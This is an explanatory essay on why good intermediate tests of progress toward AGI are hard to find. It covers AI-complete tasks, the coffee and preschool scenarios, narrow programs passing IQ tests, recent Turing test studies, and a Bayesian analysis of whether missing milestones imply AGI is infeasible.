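# What the Lack of Good Intermediate Tests Says About the Feasibility of AGI

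## AGI, narrow AI and the search for a halfway test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine system that matches people across the broad range of cognitive tasks, including learning, reasoning, planning, using language and coping with situations nobody prepared it for. Researchers trying to build AGI found it fairly easy to name a test for a finished system but much harder to name one for being halfway there, because a specialised program could seemingly pass any lesser test without bringing AGI closer. Some people take that difficulty as a reason to doubt that anyone can build AGI, or that the goal is clear enough to work toward.

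No definition of AGI is universally accepted, but most are variations on the one above. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes systems with "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans". Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to organise the field, liked a more abstract wording, "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, repeated in *What is AGI?* (2013). The more recent *A Definition of AGI* sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

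Narrow AI, by contrast, is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, and it can't apply its skill elsewhere until somebody rebuilds it. Adams and colleagues gave two examples from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but could not apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in early 2011, but wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered. To move Watson into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score new data for it. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person for every new kind of task.

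Combining many narrow programs does not obviously bring them closer to general intelligence. MIRI gave a bundle of the best specialised programs available as an example of something that would not qualify. Such a bundle might do many things well, but it would still be unable to apply what it had learned in one domain to another.

### AI-complete tasks

AI researchers call tasks that seem to require the whole of intelligence "AI-complete". Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with NP-complete problems. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP into which a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP. Similarly, solving one AI-complete task is meant to amount to solving them all. This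 report uses the newer term "AGI-complete" for a task that only a system with general intelligence could do.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article that goes back to 1991, the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro called an area of research AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. His list included natural language, vision, learning and robotics, with a short argument for each. For language, he argued that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into words, and that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. For learning, he argued that the ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence by learning it.

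These arguments are much weaker than proofs of NP-completeness, which show mathematically that one problem can be converted into another. They rest on a judgement about what a task requires, and that judgement changes with how the task is described. Shapiro's own argument that vision is AI-complete depends on taking the word "interpreting" broadly enough. Translation between languages used to appear on lists of AI-complete tasks, and language models now translate. Whether translation still belongs on those lists depends on how much general intelligence one thinks a language model has.

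Shapiro also noticed a difficulty with measuring the field by tasks. One of the oldest definitions of AI is the attempt to program computers to do what, until recently, only people could do. On that definition, a task leaves the field as soon as a program masters it, so "AI is left with only its failures". Shapiro's example was SAINT, James Slagle's symbolic integration program, the first to reach the level of a freshman calculus student. SAINT counted as AI when Slagle wrote it, but many people do not think of the much stronger commercial systems that followed as results of AI research.

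An intermediate test is meant to show partial progress toward AGI, so a system must be able to pass it before AGI exists. An AGI-complete task cannot serve as one, because only an AGI can do it. Giving marks for part of the task makes that part the real test, and the same question then applies to it. Any other task can, by definition, be done by some system without general intelligence, which might be a half-built AGI or a narrow program that does not lead to AGI. The people looking for a halfway test needed a task that a half-built AGI could do and a narrow program could not, and the definitions do not guarantee that such a task exists.

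### A small field looks for milestones

The small group of people who worried most about this did so because mainstream AI had turned from general-purpose systems to special-purpose ones in the 1970s and 1980s. It had done so partly because the general problem had proved so hard. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that is still updated, dates the start of a separate AGI field to a book with the same title that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2006. About 40 researchers came to a workshop that year, and a conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. The 2009 conference drew 67 submissions, according to the abstract of Goertzel (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*.

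AGI was a research programme, a line of research held together over many years by shared aims and basic assumptions, though researchers shared the aims much more than the assumptions. Wang sorts AGI projects by what they try to copy from human intelligence: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, problem-solving capability, a set of cognitive functions, or general principles of rationality. Wang thinks the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach the others. The projects therefore had no common list of parts to complete, and a team that had finished its memory system might regard that as a third of the work while another team might see no progress.

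In *AGI Intelligence Testing*, published in September 2008, Goertzel wrote that it is "not so hard" to tell when one has achieved human-level AGI, but that assessing incremental progress is "a much subtler matter". He proposed enrolling AGI systems in existing online courses. He also proposed a series of preschool tests for systems that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world, which he considered of more immediate interest. Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) developed the preschool idea for early-stage systems in *AGI Preschool*.

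The final tests for AGI take their standard from human adults, whose abilities are familiar. A child may be the only comparable standard for the halfway point, which is why a preschool appealed. But a machine need not reach adult intelligence by the route a child takes.

John Laird and Pat Langley organized two workshops on evaluation and metrics for human-level AI, in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009. In October 2009, Goertzel and Itamar Arel brought a group to the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap to AGI. According to a participant's report, Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the main obstacle was that "we don't really know how intelligence works", or which pieces of it are essential. The group therefore began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do and that no hand-coded narrow AI could. The classic candidate was the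 Turing test, in which a machine must convince judges in a text conversation that it is human. The participants thought this was too high a bar for their purpose and partly a test of the wrong thing, since it also requires skill at fooling people.

In a 2012 paper, Adams and colleagues used human development from birth to adulthood as a map and placed seven scenarios on it as milestones, including a preschool, a school reading curriculum and learning unfamiliar video games. They chose not to specify the order in which a system should acquire its abilities. Some approaches to AGI begin with perception and movement and add language later, while others begin with language and logic, so any fixed order would have favoured one camp. The decision was sensible, but without an order, a builder cannot use the map to work out which milestone comes halfway.

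Adams and colleagues did offer a rough scale. The builders of a system that performed well, in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25 percent of the listed competency areas could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50 percent they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 percent they would seem to be almost there. Adams and colleagues did not present this as a rigorous or objective measure of percentage progress, and they were right not to. The scale works only if the areas are about equally hard and if success in half of them makes the other half easier to reach. The second condition is doubtful. Adams and colleagues themselves quoted a 2010 warning from Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the rest while still meeting the first ones, so a system could cover half the list and have no way to reach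 the other half.

### The puzzle as Goertzel and Wigmore posed it

*Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, a June 2011 blog post by Goertzel and Jared Wigmore, gives the clearest statement of the difficulty. There are "some fairly obvious candidates" for testing whether a system has reached the final goal (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011): the Turing test, a version of it conducted by video, and the Robot College Student test, in which a machine has to pass university, judged exactly as a human student would be. AGI researchers disagreed about which of these was the most meaningful, but broadly agreed that several goals of this kind made sense. The difficulty was how to measure whether a system was 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there.

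Few people would insist on an exact percentage, and a test would be useful even if it showed only that this year's system was closer to AGI than last year's. The objection that Goertzel and Wigmore went on to describe applies equally to this simpler test.

There are many practical tests for a part-built AGI, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or answering questions about a story. Passing one is evidence of progress if the system passes by means of a certain design and a certain theory of general intelligence is correct. Without that theory, the pass is not evidence of progress, because somebody else might have passed the same test with a program designed for that test alone. AGI researchers call this "gaming" a test, which means passing it by a method that does not bring the builder closer to what the test was meant to detect. For every test that Goertzel and Wigmore considered,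 a significant share of AGI researchers suspected that it could be gamed in this way.

One researcher could think a test captured the crux of the whole AGI problem, while another thought narrow AI could easily pass it. Goertzel and Wigmore saw no way to settle such a disagreement except to have many people try very hard, over a long time, to pass the test by narrow means. Because a test's worth becomes clear only after those attempts, the test is little help to a research group that wants to know this year whether it is on the right path.

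Goertzel narrowed the claim further in the comments under the post. A team working within one approach can measure its progress quite well, in a way that will convince anyone who already has confidence in the approach. It is hard to find a theory-independent measure, one based only on what the system accomplishes, which people can accept without knowing the system's internals or believing in the principles behind it. Goertzel and Wigmore wanted such a measure largely to show progress to sceptics, funders and possible collaborators, who do not share the builders' theory.

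Goertzel and Wigmore considered two explanations for why nobody had found a good halfway test. Researchers might not have been clever enough yet, in which case more work would turn one up, or the idea of such a test might itself be faulty. They said they did not know which was right, but in the post they argued for the second. Their reasoning was that the parts of a general intelligence may do little until nearly all of them are in place, so a simpler specialised program beats the unfinished system at any given task.

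Both explanations predict a run of failed proposals, so they would be hard to tell apart for a long time. In 2011 the run was still short. A few dozen people had worked on the question for a few years, without a system that anyone considered halfway to AGI, so it was too early to rule out a mere lack of ingenuity. Not much had changed three years later. Goertzel (2014) wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, that measures for the achievement of human-level AGI "may be relatively straightforward", while measures of partial progress "remain more controversial and problematic".

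Goertzel and Wigmore never doubted the goal of AGI. If the idea of a halfway test was faulty, they blamed the way unfinished minds behave, and they thought a finished one would be recognisable enough. A sceptic can accept nearly everything in their post and still place the fault in the goal itself. People who have a clear idea of a whole usually have some idea of what it is to have part of it. There may also be less agreement on final tests than there seems to be, since people can agree that a robot with a university degree would be impressive without being able to say what property the degree is evidence of. If nobody can say what half of a general intelligence would be, is AGI a definite goal without milestones, or is it not yet definite enough for anyone to build toward?

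## How intermediate tests fail

It is hard to design a test of partial progress toward AGI. If a task requires full general intelligence, builders get only a yes-or-no result at the very end. If it doesn't, a program written for that one task may pass.

A test can be useful even if some specialised program could pass it, so the dilemma is less strict than it looks. Suppose half of the teams making real progress toward AGI would pass a test, and half of the teams building specialised programs would pass it too. A pass then gives no information about which kind of team it is. If only one specialised program in twenty would pass, a pass multiplies by ten the odds that the team is making real progress. A halfway test therefore has to be much harder to game than to pass honestly, but not impossible to game. However, nobody knows these rates when a test is new, and they change when somebody finds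 an easier trick.

### What a good test would need

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Brandon Rohrer's *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* proposes seven properties for an ideal benchmark: fitness, breadth, specificity, low cost, simplicity, range and task focus.

Fitness and breadth protect a benchmark against gaming. A benchmark has fitness if doing well on it means solving the right problem. Rohrer imagined a company that judges its health and safety by its number of reported injuries. The easiest way for it to get a perfect score is for nobody to work. A benchmark has breadth if doing well on it requires a wide range of problem-solving ability. According to Rohrer, AGI researchers commonly felt that supplying that range through hand-coded knowledge or specialised shortcuts was a kind of cheating.

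Specificity means that the benchmark gives a number, and range means that it works for primitive systems as well as advanced ones. The Turing test gives only a pass or a fail, so it is of little use for systems nowhere near passing. Rohrer suggested grading such tests by comparing machines with people of various ages, or even with other species. Rohrer thought a benchmark with enough range would also answer critics who called AGI out of reach, because it would give the field near-term goals for reporting progress.

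The test must be cheap enough for researchers to afford and simple enough for funders and journalists to understand. Task focus means scoring a system only on what it does, without favouring any method of building it. Goertzel and Wigmore later asked for the same thing, which they called a theory-independent measure.

It is hard for one test to meet all seven criteria. A judge who can look inside a system will often see that it is a specialised program, but the task focus criterion rules that evidence out. The judge then has to expose specialised programs by giving them many different tasks, which costs money and makes the result harder to express as one number. Rohrer returned to the subject in *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), which offered two example benchmarks and said that they met most of the criteria. In one of them, a human coach directs a machine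 through an unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar place.

### Scenarios from preschool to high school

Adams and colleagues put breadth first. They wanted environments that are complex, changeable and shared with other agents, because they expected these features to exclude most narrow AI from the start. They counted seven scenarios, which they described under six headings.

In the video-game scenario, a system gets a game's picture, sound and score, and a controller, but no access to the game's code. It has to work out how to play by trying things, and its developers have never seen some of the games. Adams and colleagues thought even *Pong* might be too hard to start with, and imagined the games eventually becoming as complex as *Half-Life*.

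The preschool scenario puts a robot, or a figure in a virtual world, among activity areas such as a table of blocks and a circle of chairs for conversation. Examiners give it versions of the tasks psychologists use with young children. In one, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. After Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

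In the reading scenario, a system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as children. It has to follow picture books in which most of the story is in the pictures, and later judge an author's purpose and fairness. In story and scene comprehension, it watches a film or cartoon and retells it in words, or turns a story into another form, such as a film sequence.

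In the school scenario, the system joins a real high-school class as a figure on a big screen. It learns from the students' textbook, and examiners assess its social behaviour and its approach to problems as well as its answers. Hidden staff may see and hear for it, so a team can work on learning before it has solved vision and speech.

These scenarios are broad in Rohrer's sense but not very specific. Adams and colleagues sketched a few example tasks and left the full list, with its numerical measures of performance, for later. Without a pass mark, two people can watch the same system in the same classroom and disagree about whether it has passed.

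### The coffee test

The remaining scenario comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted in a 2007 interview that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Adams and colleagues' version, the robot has to knock on the front door, explain itself to a householder who has no special knowledge of robots, find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. A ten-year-old who had spent a week practising in various homes could do this almost anywhere.

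Adams and colleagues considered the test "extremely difficult to cheat". A builder could give the robot a database of every coffee maker on the market, but programming the movements for every combination of machine, container and worktop would be prohibitively expensive. They argued that the only reasonably economical approach is to build a robot that can learn, and that such a robot could also learn any similar household chore.

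Goertzel and Wigmore had listed the same test first among those that some researchers expected narrow AI to game. Goertzel was an author of both texts, which came out less than a year apart. The earlier one reported what researchers suspected and the later one argued for an answer, so they do not contradict each other. But the later argument depends on cost, and costs change. A company with enough money could record people making coffee in thousands of homes and train a robot only on those recordings. That robot might pass the test in an unfamiliar house and still be unable to fold a towel.

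Adams and colleagues called the test the equivalent of a Turing test for a system with a body, which would make it a test of full general intelligence, but Goertzel and Wigmore listed it as a test of partial progress. Until a system can do a task, researchers can only guess whether the task requires full general intelligence.

One way to make gaming harder is to look at how a system acquired its skill. Richard Loosemore, another researcher in the field, suggested in the comments on the 2011 post that a coffee-making robot should impress people only if it could show a history of learning its skills, including making coffee. Goertzel thought this was sensible but could still be gamed, because someone could program in the finished skill and have the robot reveal it step by step.

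### Tests that fell to narrow programs

These suspicions had precedents in chess and *Jeopardy!*. Both games looked to the public like milestones toward machine intelligence, but narrow AI won at both. Watson's victory in February 2011 prompted the intelligence researcher Douglas Detterman to propose a harder challenge. He offered to work with the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* and others on a new set of intelligence tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score, but he doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

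Sanghi and Dowe (2003) had described a first attempt eight years earlier, in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. Their program, about 960 lines of Perl, used keywords to identify each question's type, then applied a fixed method for that type. For a number series, it checked for a few common patterns, such as adding the same amount each time or adding the previous two numbers. For word puzzles, it tried entries from a word list until one fitted. It averaged 96.27 on 12 IQ tests, compared with a human average of around 100.

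The result is weaker than it sounds. Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions by hand before giving them to the program. For questions the program could not handle, such as those with pictures, they gave it the score that random guessing would earn on average. Eight of the 12 tests came from one author, Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 105 on those. On the other four it scored 108, 84, 60 and 59. It did well on tests heavy in mathematics and patterns, and badly on tests of language and general knowledge.

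Even so, the program achieved its makers' aim, which was to show that IQ tests measure intelligence in people but not in machines. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes it as an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. In people, skill at completing a series goes together with many other abilities, so a test of that skill can be used to estimate the others. A program can have that skill alone. Goertzel made the same point about verbal analogies in an email discussion that followed the 2011 post, saying that people who are good at them tend to be good at much else, while the programs that solved them reasonably well had no other useful abilities.

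A more principled test, the C-test, did no better. Hernández-Orallo had helped to devise it in the late 1990s. It is a set of series puzzles, and the difficulty of each series is defined as, roughly, the number of instructions in the shortest program that would generate it. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on some IQ tests, but the Perl program scored slightly better on it than people did. An exact definition of difficulty did not stop a narrow program from passing, because the difficulty of a puzzle is little evidence of how many other things its solver can do.

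### When it is fair to discount a pass

When a machine passes such a test, people often conclude that the test never required intelligence. This habit is called the AI effect, and it leaves AI with only its failures, as Shapiro complained. Defenders of AI call it moving the goalposts, while sceptics reply that they have learned the test was a poor measure of intelligence. Either side can be right, depending on the case.

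The best reason to discount a pass is evidence that the skill doesn't extend beyond the test. Sanghi and Dowe admitted that a small change in the format of a question would make their program "fall over". A person who can continue a number series can still do it when the question is reworded, so this is good evidence that the program didn't have the same ability. Deep Blue's skill was similarly limited to chess. Understanding how a machine passed is a much worse reason to discount the result. The builders of a finished AGI could also explain at least partly how it worked, so anyone who discounts every method they understand has ruled out AGI in advance.

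The timing of the objection also matters. If a critic said beforehand that narrow methods could pass a test, a narrow program that passes confirms the prediction. Critics who accepted the test until a machine passed may still be right, but they should say what evidence they would accept instead.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo described how replacing tests can go wrong. After a program passes some IQ tests, psychologists could easily put together a new set that people pass and the program fails. Programmers would then improve the program, and the psychologists would have to choose new tests again. CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors, have developed this way. They are useful for telling people from current machines, but nobody thinks that reading distorted letters measures intelligence. A critic who always picks whatever machines can't do yet will always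 have a test that machines fail, but those failures won't show how far machines are from AGI.

### The record by late 2026

| Test | Passed? | System | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Yes, in 1997 | Deep Blue | Narrow |
| Winning *Jeopardy!* | Yes, in 2011 | Watson | Narrow |
| An average score on IQ tests | Roughly, in 2003, with human help | Sanghi and Dowe's program | Narrow |
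| Learning unfamiliar video games | In part, by 2015 | DeepMind's Atari player | General learning method, trained separately on each game |
| Reading, stories and school | The written parts, arguably | Large language models | General-purpose |
| Preschool | A matter of judgement, with no pass mark | None to name | – |
| Coffee in a stranger's house | Not by July 2026 | Robots have made coffee in single demonstrations | Mixed |
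| Turing test | Yes, first reported in 2025 | GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, later GPT-5 | General-purpose |

The video-game result does not fit neatly into either half of the dilemma. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It used the same design for every game but trained a new copy on each, so the method was fairly general but each trained copy was narrow. Adams and colleagues wanted to see a system learn games that its developers had not prepared for, but they did not say whether it could be retrained from scratch for each game.

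Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, now routinely answer questions about stories and textbook chapters, and they can do many other things too. This covers much of the written work in the reading and school scenarios, but not the classroom relationships. Learning from so much text also creates a new way to game the written tasks. The puzzle about Sam and the ball is a version of a well-known psychological test, and a model's training text may include many copies of it with the answers.

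No robot is known to have passed the coffee test as Adams and colleagues stated it. In March 2025 the University of Edinburgh announced a robot that can prepare coffee in a busy kitchen (*Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot*), and TechSpot has described Memo, a wheeled robot from the company Sunday Robotics, making an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. Both are advances on the robots of 2012, but making coffee in one kitchen doesn't show that a robot can do it in a stranger's house, which is the hard part of the test. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, gives 2034 as experts' median forecast for a strict version, in which a robot makes coffee in three unfamiliar homes without a mistake. Gunz doesn't name the experts, so the date deserves little weight.

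Physical dexterity may not be the only obstacle. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* describes an informal trial from December 2025 in which a language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, directed a person who did the physical work. The model made three mistakes it could not recover from without human help. This was one trial with a model that its makers have since replaced, but it tested planning separately from physical handling, which a robot demonstration does not.

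### The Turing test

Goertzel and Wigmore counted the Turing test among the final tests. Turing started from a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, replaced the man with a machine, and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. The figure of 70 percent correct guesses after five minutes, which many people remember as the pass mark, came from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out.

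In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then say which was the person. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will pick the machine about half the time. In 1,023 games with students and paid online participants, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, so they were not just guessing. In 15-minute conversations, they picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa again 56 percent of the time.

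The models that passed had instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. With only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, GPT-4.5 scored 36 percent. The character instructions don't invalidate the pass, since every program needs instructions of some kind. But they roughly doubled the score without making the model any more intelligent, so the score can't be a good measure of intelligence.

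The interrogators' behavior suggests the same thing. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. One of the most reliable reasons they gave for their decisions was that a witness didn't know something, so to pass as human, the models had to appear less knowledgeable than they were. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

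Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks alone could not explain the models' success, because a machine that scores above 50 percent has to seem more human than most of the real people it competes with. This is a fair point about imitation, which the models clearly did very well. It gives less support to the test as a measure of intelligence because, as Jones and Bergen also say, a witness wins by matching the interrogator's idea of a person, and that idea may have little to do with intelligence.

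*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed the Turing test in Finnish. The researchers had expected Finnish judges to catch it more often than judges in English-language studies, partly because models learn from much less Finnish text. The paper also mentions that some other versions of the test have had different results. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, argues that a model shouldn't be said to have "passed" until it succeeds under stricter conditions. Turing left many details unspecified, including who the judges should be and whether to reward them for being right, so expert judges and conversations of several hours would be fair extensions of his test. People who want these stricter tests should say now what they would conclude if a machine passed.

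Discounting the result is not simply moving the goalposts. The Knoxville group had already objected in 2009 that the test rewards skill at fooling people, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote in 2012 that it tests humanity rather than intelligence. Still, most AGI researchers in 2011 had agreed that a goal of this kind made sense as a sign that AGI had arrived. After a machine reached it, people went on arguing about how far away AGI was. The contrast between clear final tests and doubtful intermediate ones, which had made the halfway problem look so puzzling, was therefore smaller than it seemed. Researchers had missed the faults in their best-known final test partly because no machine had come close to passing it.

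The way the Turing test was passed also fits the dilemma poorly. People had spent 75 years writing programs to pass it, without success by Jones and Bergen's account. The first systems to pass were general-purpose models that could also write code and summarise contracts, and few people regarded them as finished AGIs. Judging by that record, the test was rather hard for narrow programs to game, which is what the Knoxville group had wanted from a halfway test. But it would have been a poor measure of progress. With only the short instruction, GPT-4o scored 21 percent, slightly below ELIZA, although it is far more capable than any system from the 1960s.

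## The argument from missing tests to an unreachable goal

A sceptic can turn the failed search for a halfway test into an argument against AGI itself:

1. Researchers have searched seriously for an intermediate test of progress toward AGI and have found none that they accept.
2. If AGI were feasible, such tests would exist, and a serious search would probably have found one.
3. So AGI is probably not feasible.

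This version of the argument is a reconstruction and doesn't belong to any particular author. Several writers accept something like the first premise without drawing the conclusion. Herbert Roitblat, in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), calls general intelligence an ill-structured problem, meaning that nobody can list the possible moves toward a solution in advance. Nobody can judge how useful a given move is either, because there is no quantitative way to estimate how close anyone is to the goal. This claim about measurement leaves open whether the goal can be reached.

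Other writers blame missing groundwork. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) compares AGI to a mountain that incremental research can wear down only once it has a good starting point, including a clear description of what researchers want. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls the direct pursuit of AGI premature because the intermediate capabilities that any AGI would depend on are not ready, but describes this argument as "not anti-AGI".

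In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015), Arthur Franz complained that nobody could tell whether the field was 10 percent of the way to general intelligence or halfway, and proposed a way to measure progress. Franz thought the unsolved core of the problem was compression, which means finding short programs that reproduce a given set of data. The proposed measure was therefore the level of complexity up to which a system could compress every string of symbols. This measure depends on Franz's theory, so people who doubt that intelligence is mainly compression have no reason to accept it.

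Not every reachable goal has milestones. A good combination lock can be opened, but getting three of its four digits right feels the same as getting none right. Premise 2 still sounds plausible because most engineering goals do have milestones. Engineers who want to bridge a strait, for example, can bridge a river first.

### Three different conclusions

People who say that AGI is not feasible may mean any of three things:

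- **AGI is impossible.** No machine, or no machine of a kind that people know how to build, could match human abilities across the board.
- **AGI is ill-defined.** The goal is not clear enough for anyone to say what would count as reaching it.
- **AGI researchers cannot tell whether they are advancing.** The goal may be clear and reachable, but the people working on it don't know whether this year's work brought it any nearer.

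Any of these can be true without the others. Alchemists had a clear goal, since an assayer could tell whether a lump of metal was gold, but no chemical process can turn lead into gold. A government that promises to build the perfect city has an ill-defined goal, even if it could build everything it has in mind. Sailors before the late eighteenth century had no reliable way to measure longitude, so they often did not know how far they were from a port to the west, but many of them still reached it.

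The lack of intermediate tests is most relevant to whether AGI researchers can tell that they are making progress. It also gives some support to the charge that AGI is ill-defined, because doubt about what counts as halfway to AGI raises some doubt about what counts as AGI. It gives the least support to the claim that AGI is impossible. To reach that conclusion, the sceptic has to infer what machines can do from what researchers can measure, and only premise 2 supports that inference.

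### What a failed search is worth

The argument has the unreliable form "if A, then probably B; not B; so probably not A". If a lottery is fair, any given ticket will probably lose, but a winning ticket does not show that the lottery was probably rigged. Whether an observation makes a hypothesis improbable also depends on how likely the observation would have been if the hypothesis were false, and how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with.

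Bayes' rule combines these three things:

P(feasible | no test) = P(no test | feasible) × P(feasible) ÷ P(no test)

The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Suppose someone starts out undecided, with a belief of 50 percent that AGI is feasible. If AGI is infeasible, there is a 95 percent chance that researchers find no test they accept, and a 5 percent chance that they accept a bad one by mistake. If AGI is feasible, there is still a 60 percent chance that they find none. The new belief in feasibility is then

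(0.60 × 0.50) ÷ (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.30 ÷ 0.775 ≈ 0.39

So belief falls from 50 percent to about 39 percent. On these numbers, the sceptic's conclusion is only narrowly correct for someone who started undecided. Someone who started at 90 percent would only drop to about 85 percent.

The result depends mostly on the 60 percent. If AGI is feasible but progress toward it wouldn't be visible until late, as Goertzel and Wigmore suspected, the chance of finding no accepted test might be 90 percent. Belief that AGI is feasible then falls only to about 49 percent, because a failed search is almost equally likely whether or not AGI is feasible.

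This doesn't show that Goertzel and Wigmore were right. But a sceptic who relies on the missing tests has to argue separately that if AGI were feasible, there would have been signs of it along the way. The missing tests can't establish that, because both sides expect them to be missing.

### How hard people looked

The 60 percent combines two guesses, the chance that a good test exists if AGI is feasible and the chance that researchers would have found and accepted it. If those chances are 80 percent and 50 percent, researchers would have a good test 40 percent of the time and lack one 60 percent of the time.

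The table shows how different values for these guesses change an initial belief of 50 percent. It assumes that if AGI is infeasible, there is a 10 percent chance that a bad but convincing test exists, and that the search would be as likely to find that test, if it exists, as to find a good one.

| Chance that a good test exists, if AGI is feasible | Belief after a search with a 10% chance of finding a test | After a search with a 50% chance | After a search with a 90% chance |
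|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | 39% | 24% |
| 20% | 50% | 49% | 47% |

If a thorough search finds no good intermediate test, that is strong evidence that AGI is infeasible, but only if such a test would probably exist were AGI feasible. A failed casual search is almost no evidence, even if that condition holds.

For a long time, the search for good intermediate tests was more casual than thorough. The AI researcher François Chollet wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that very little attention had gone into defining human-like general intelligence rigorously or benchmarking progress toward it. He quoted Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wrote in 2007 that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet published a general survey of tests and definitions of intelligence. By Chollet's account, the long effort that Goertzel and Wigmore thought necessary had hardly begun eight years after their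 post.

*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) reviews the field's proposed tests and finds that the single-task tests provide no quantitative measure and have incomplete rules. They also depend on the assumption that the task requires general intelligence, which researchers may later withdraw. This supports the first premise as a description of the tests people had proposed, but it does not show that nobody could have proposed a better one.

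Alan Turing thought that this kind of gap could never close. In 1950 he considered the argument that no complete set of laws governs human behaviour. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, he replied that we know of no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." That is too strong as a general rule, because people who carefully search a small room for a piano can conclude that it isn't there. But the space of possible tests is large, and by 2011 a few dozen people had searched part of it.

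Premise 1 is also only the claim that researchers have found no test they *accept*, which is much weaker than the claim that no test exists. Every test on Goertzel and Wigmore's list had supporters, and some of those supporters may have been right. AGI researchers had such different aims that they would probably have disagreed about tests even if a good one existed. Their failure to agree is likely whether or not AGI is feasible, so by Bayes' rule it should change beliefs about feasibility very little.

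Since then, researchers have proposed more ways to measure progress, but agreement on them has grown much less. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) mentions a framework of levels that Google DeepMind presented in 2023 and several benchmarks from other researchers, but says the subject still lacks empirical grounding, which makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress.

A proof that no good intermediate test can exist would be a different kind of evidence. Goertzel and Wigmore expected a future science of AGI to contain theorems along the lines of their argument, though they said they had proved nothing themselves. Even such a theorem might not help the sceptic. If it showed that unfinished general systems always perform worse than narrow ones, it would explain why the tests are missing but give no reason to think the finished system is impossible.

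### The first step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of early AI, criticized the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes it as the belief that research has been moving along a continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

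The reconstructed argument starts from a lack of measurable progress and concludes that AGI is probably infeasible. Dreyfus reasoned in the opposite direction, from doubts about feasibility to doubts about measured progress. He argued that an early success doesn't guarantee a later one, because there may be a serious obstacle ahead that nobody has noticed. Late in his career he went further and argued that there was no reason to think AI was possible, so claims of incremental progress toward it made no sense. On that view, passing an intermediate test would not show that a program was partway to AI.

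If a sceptic rejects every intermediate test because the goal may not be reachable, then the lack of accepted tests is a consequence of that doubt. Offering it as fresh evidence for the doubt would be circular.

The comparison with the monkey also depends on our knowing how far away the moon is and roughly what it takes to get there, which is how we can see that climbing trees won't help. Nobody knew anything comparable about intelligence in the 1960s, so nobody could be sure which programs were dead ends.

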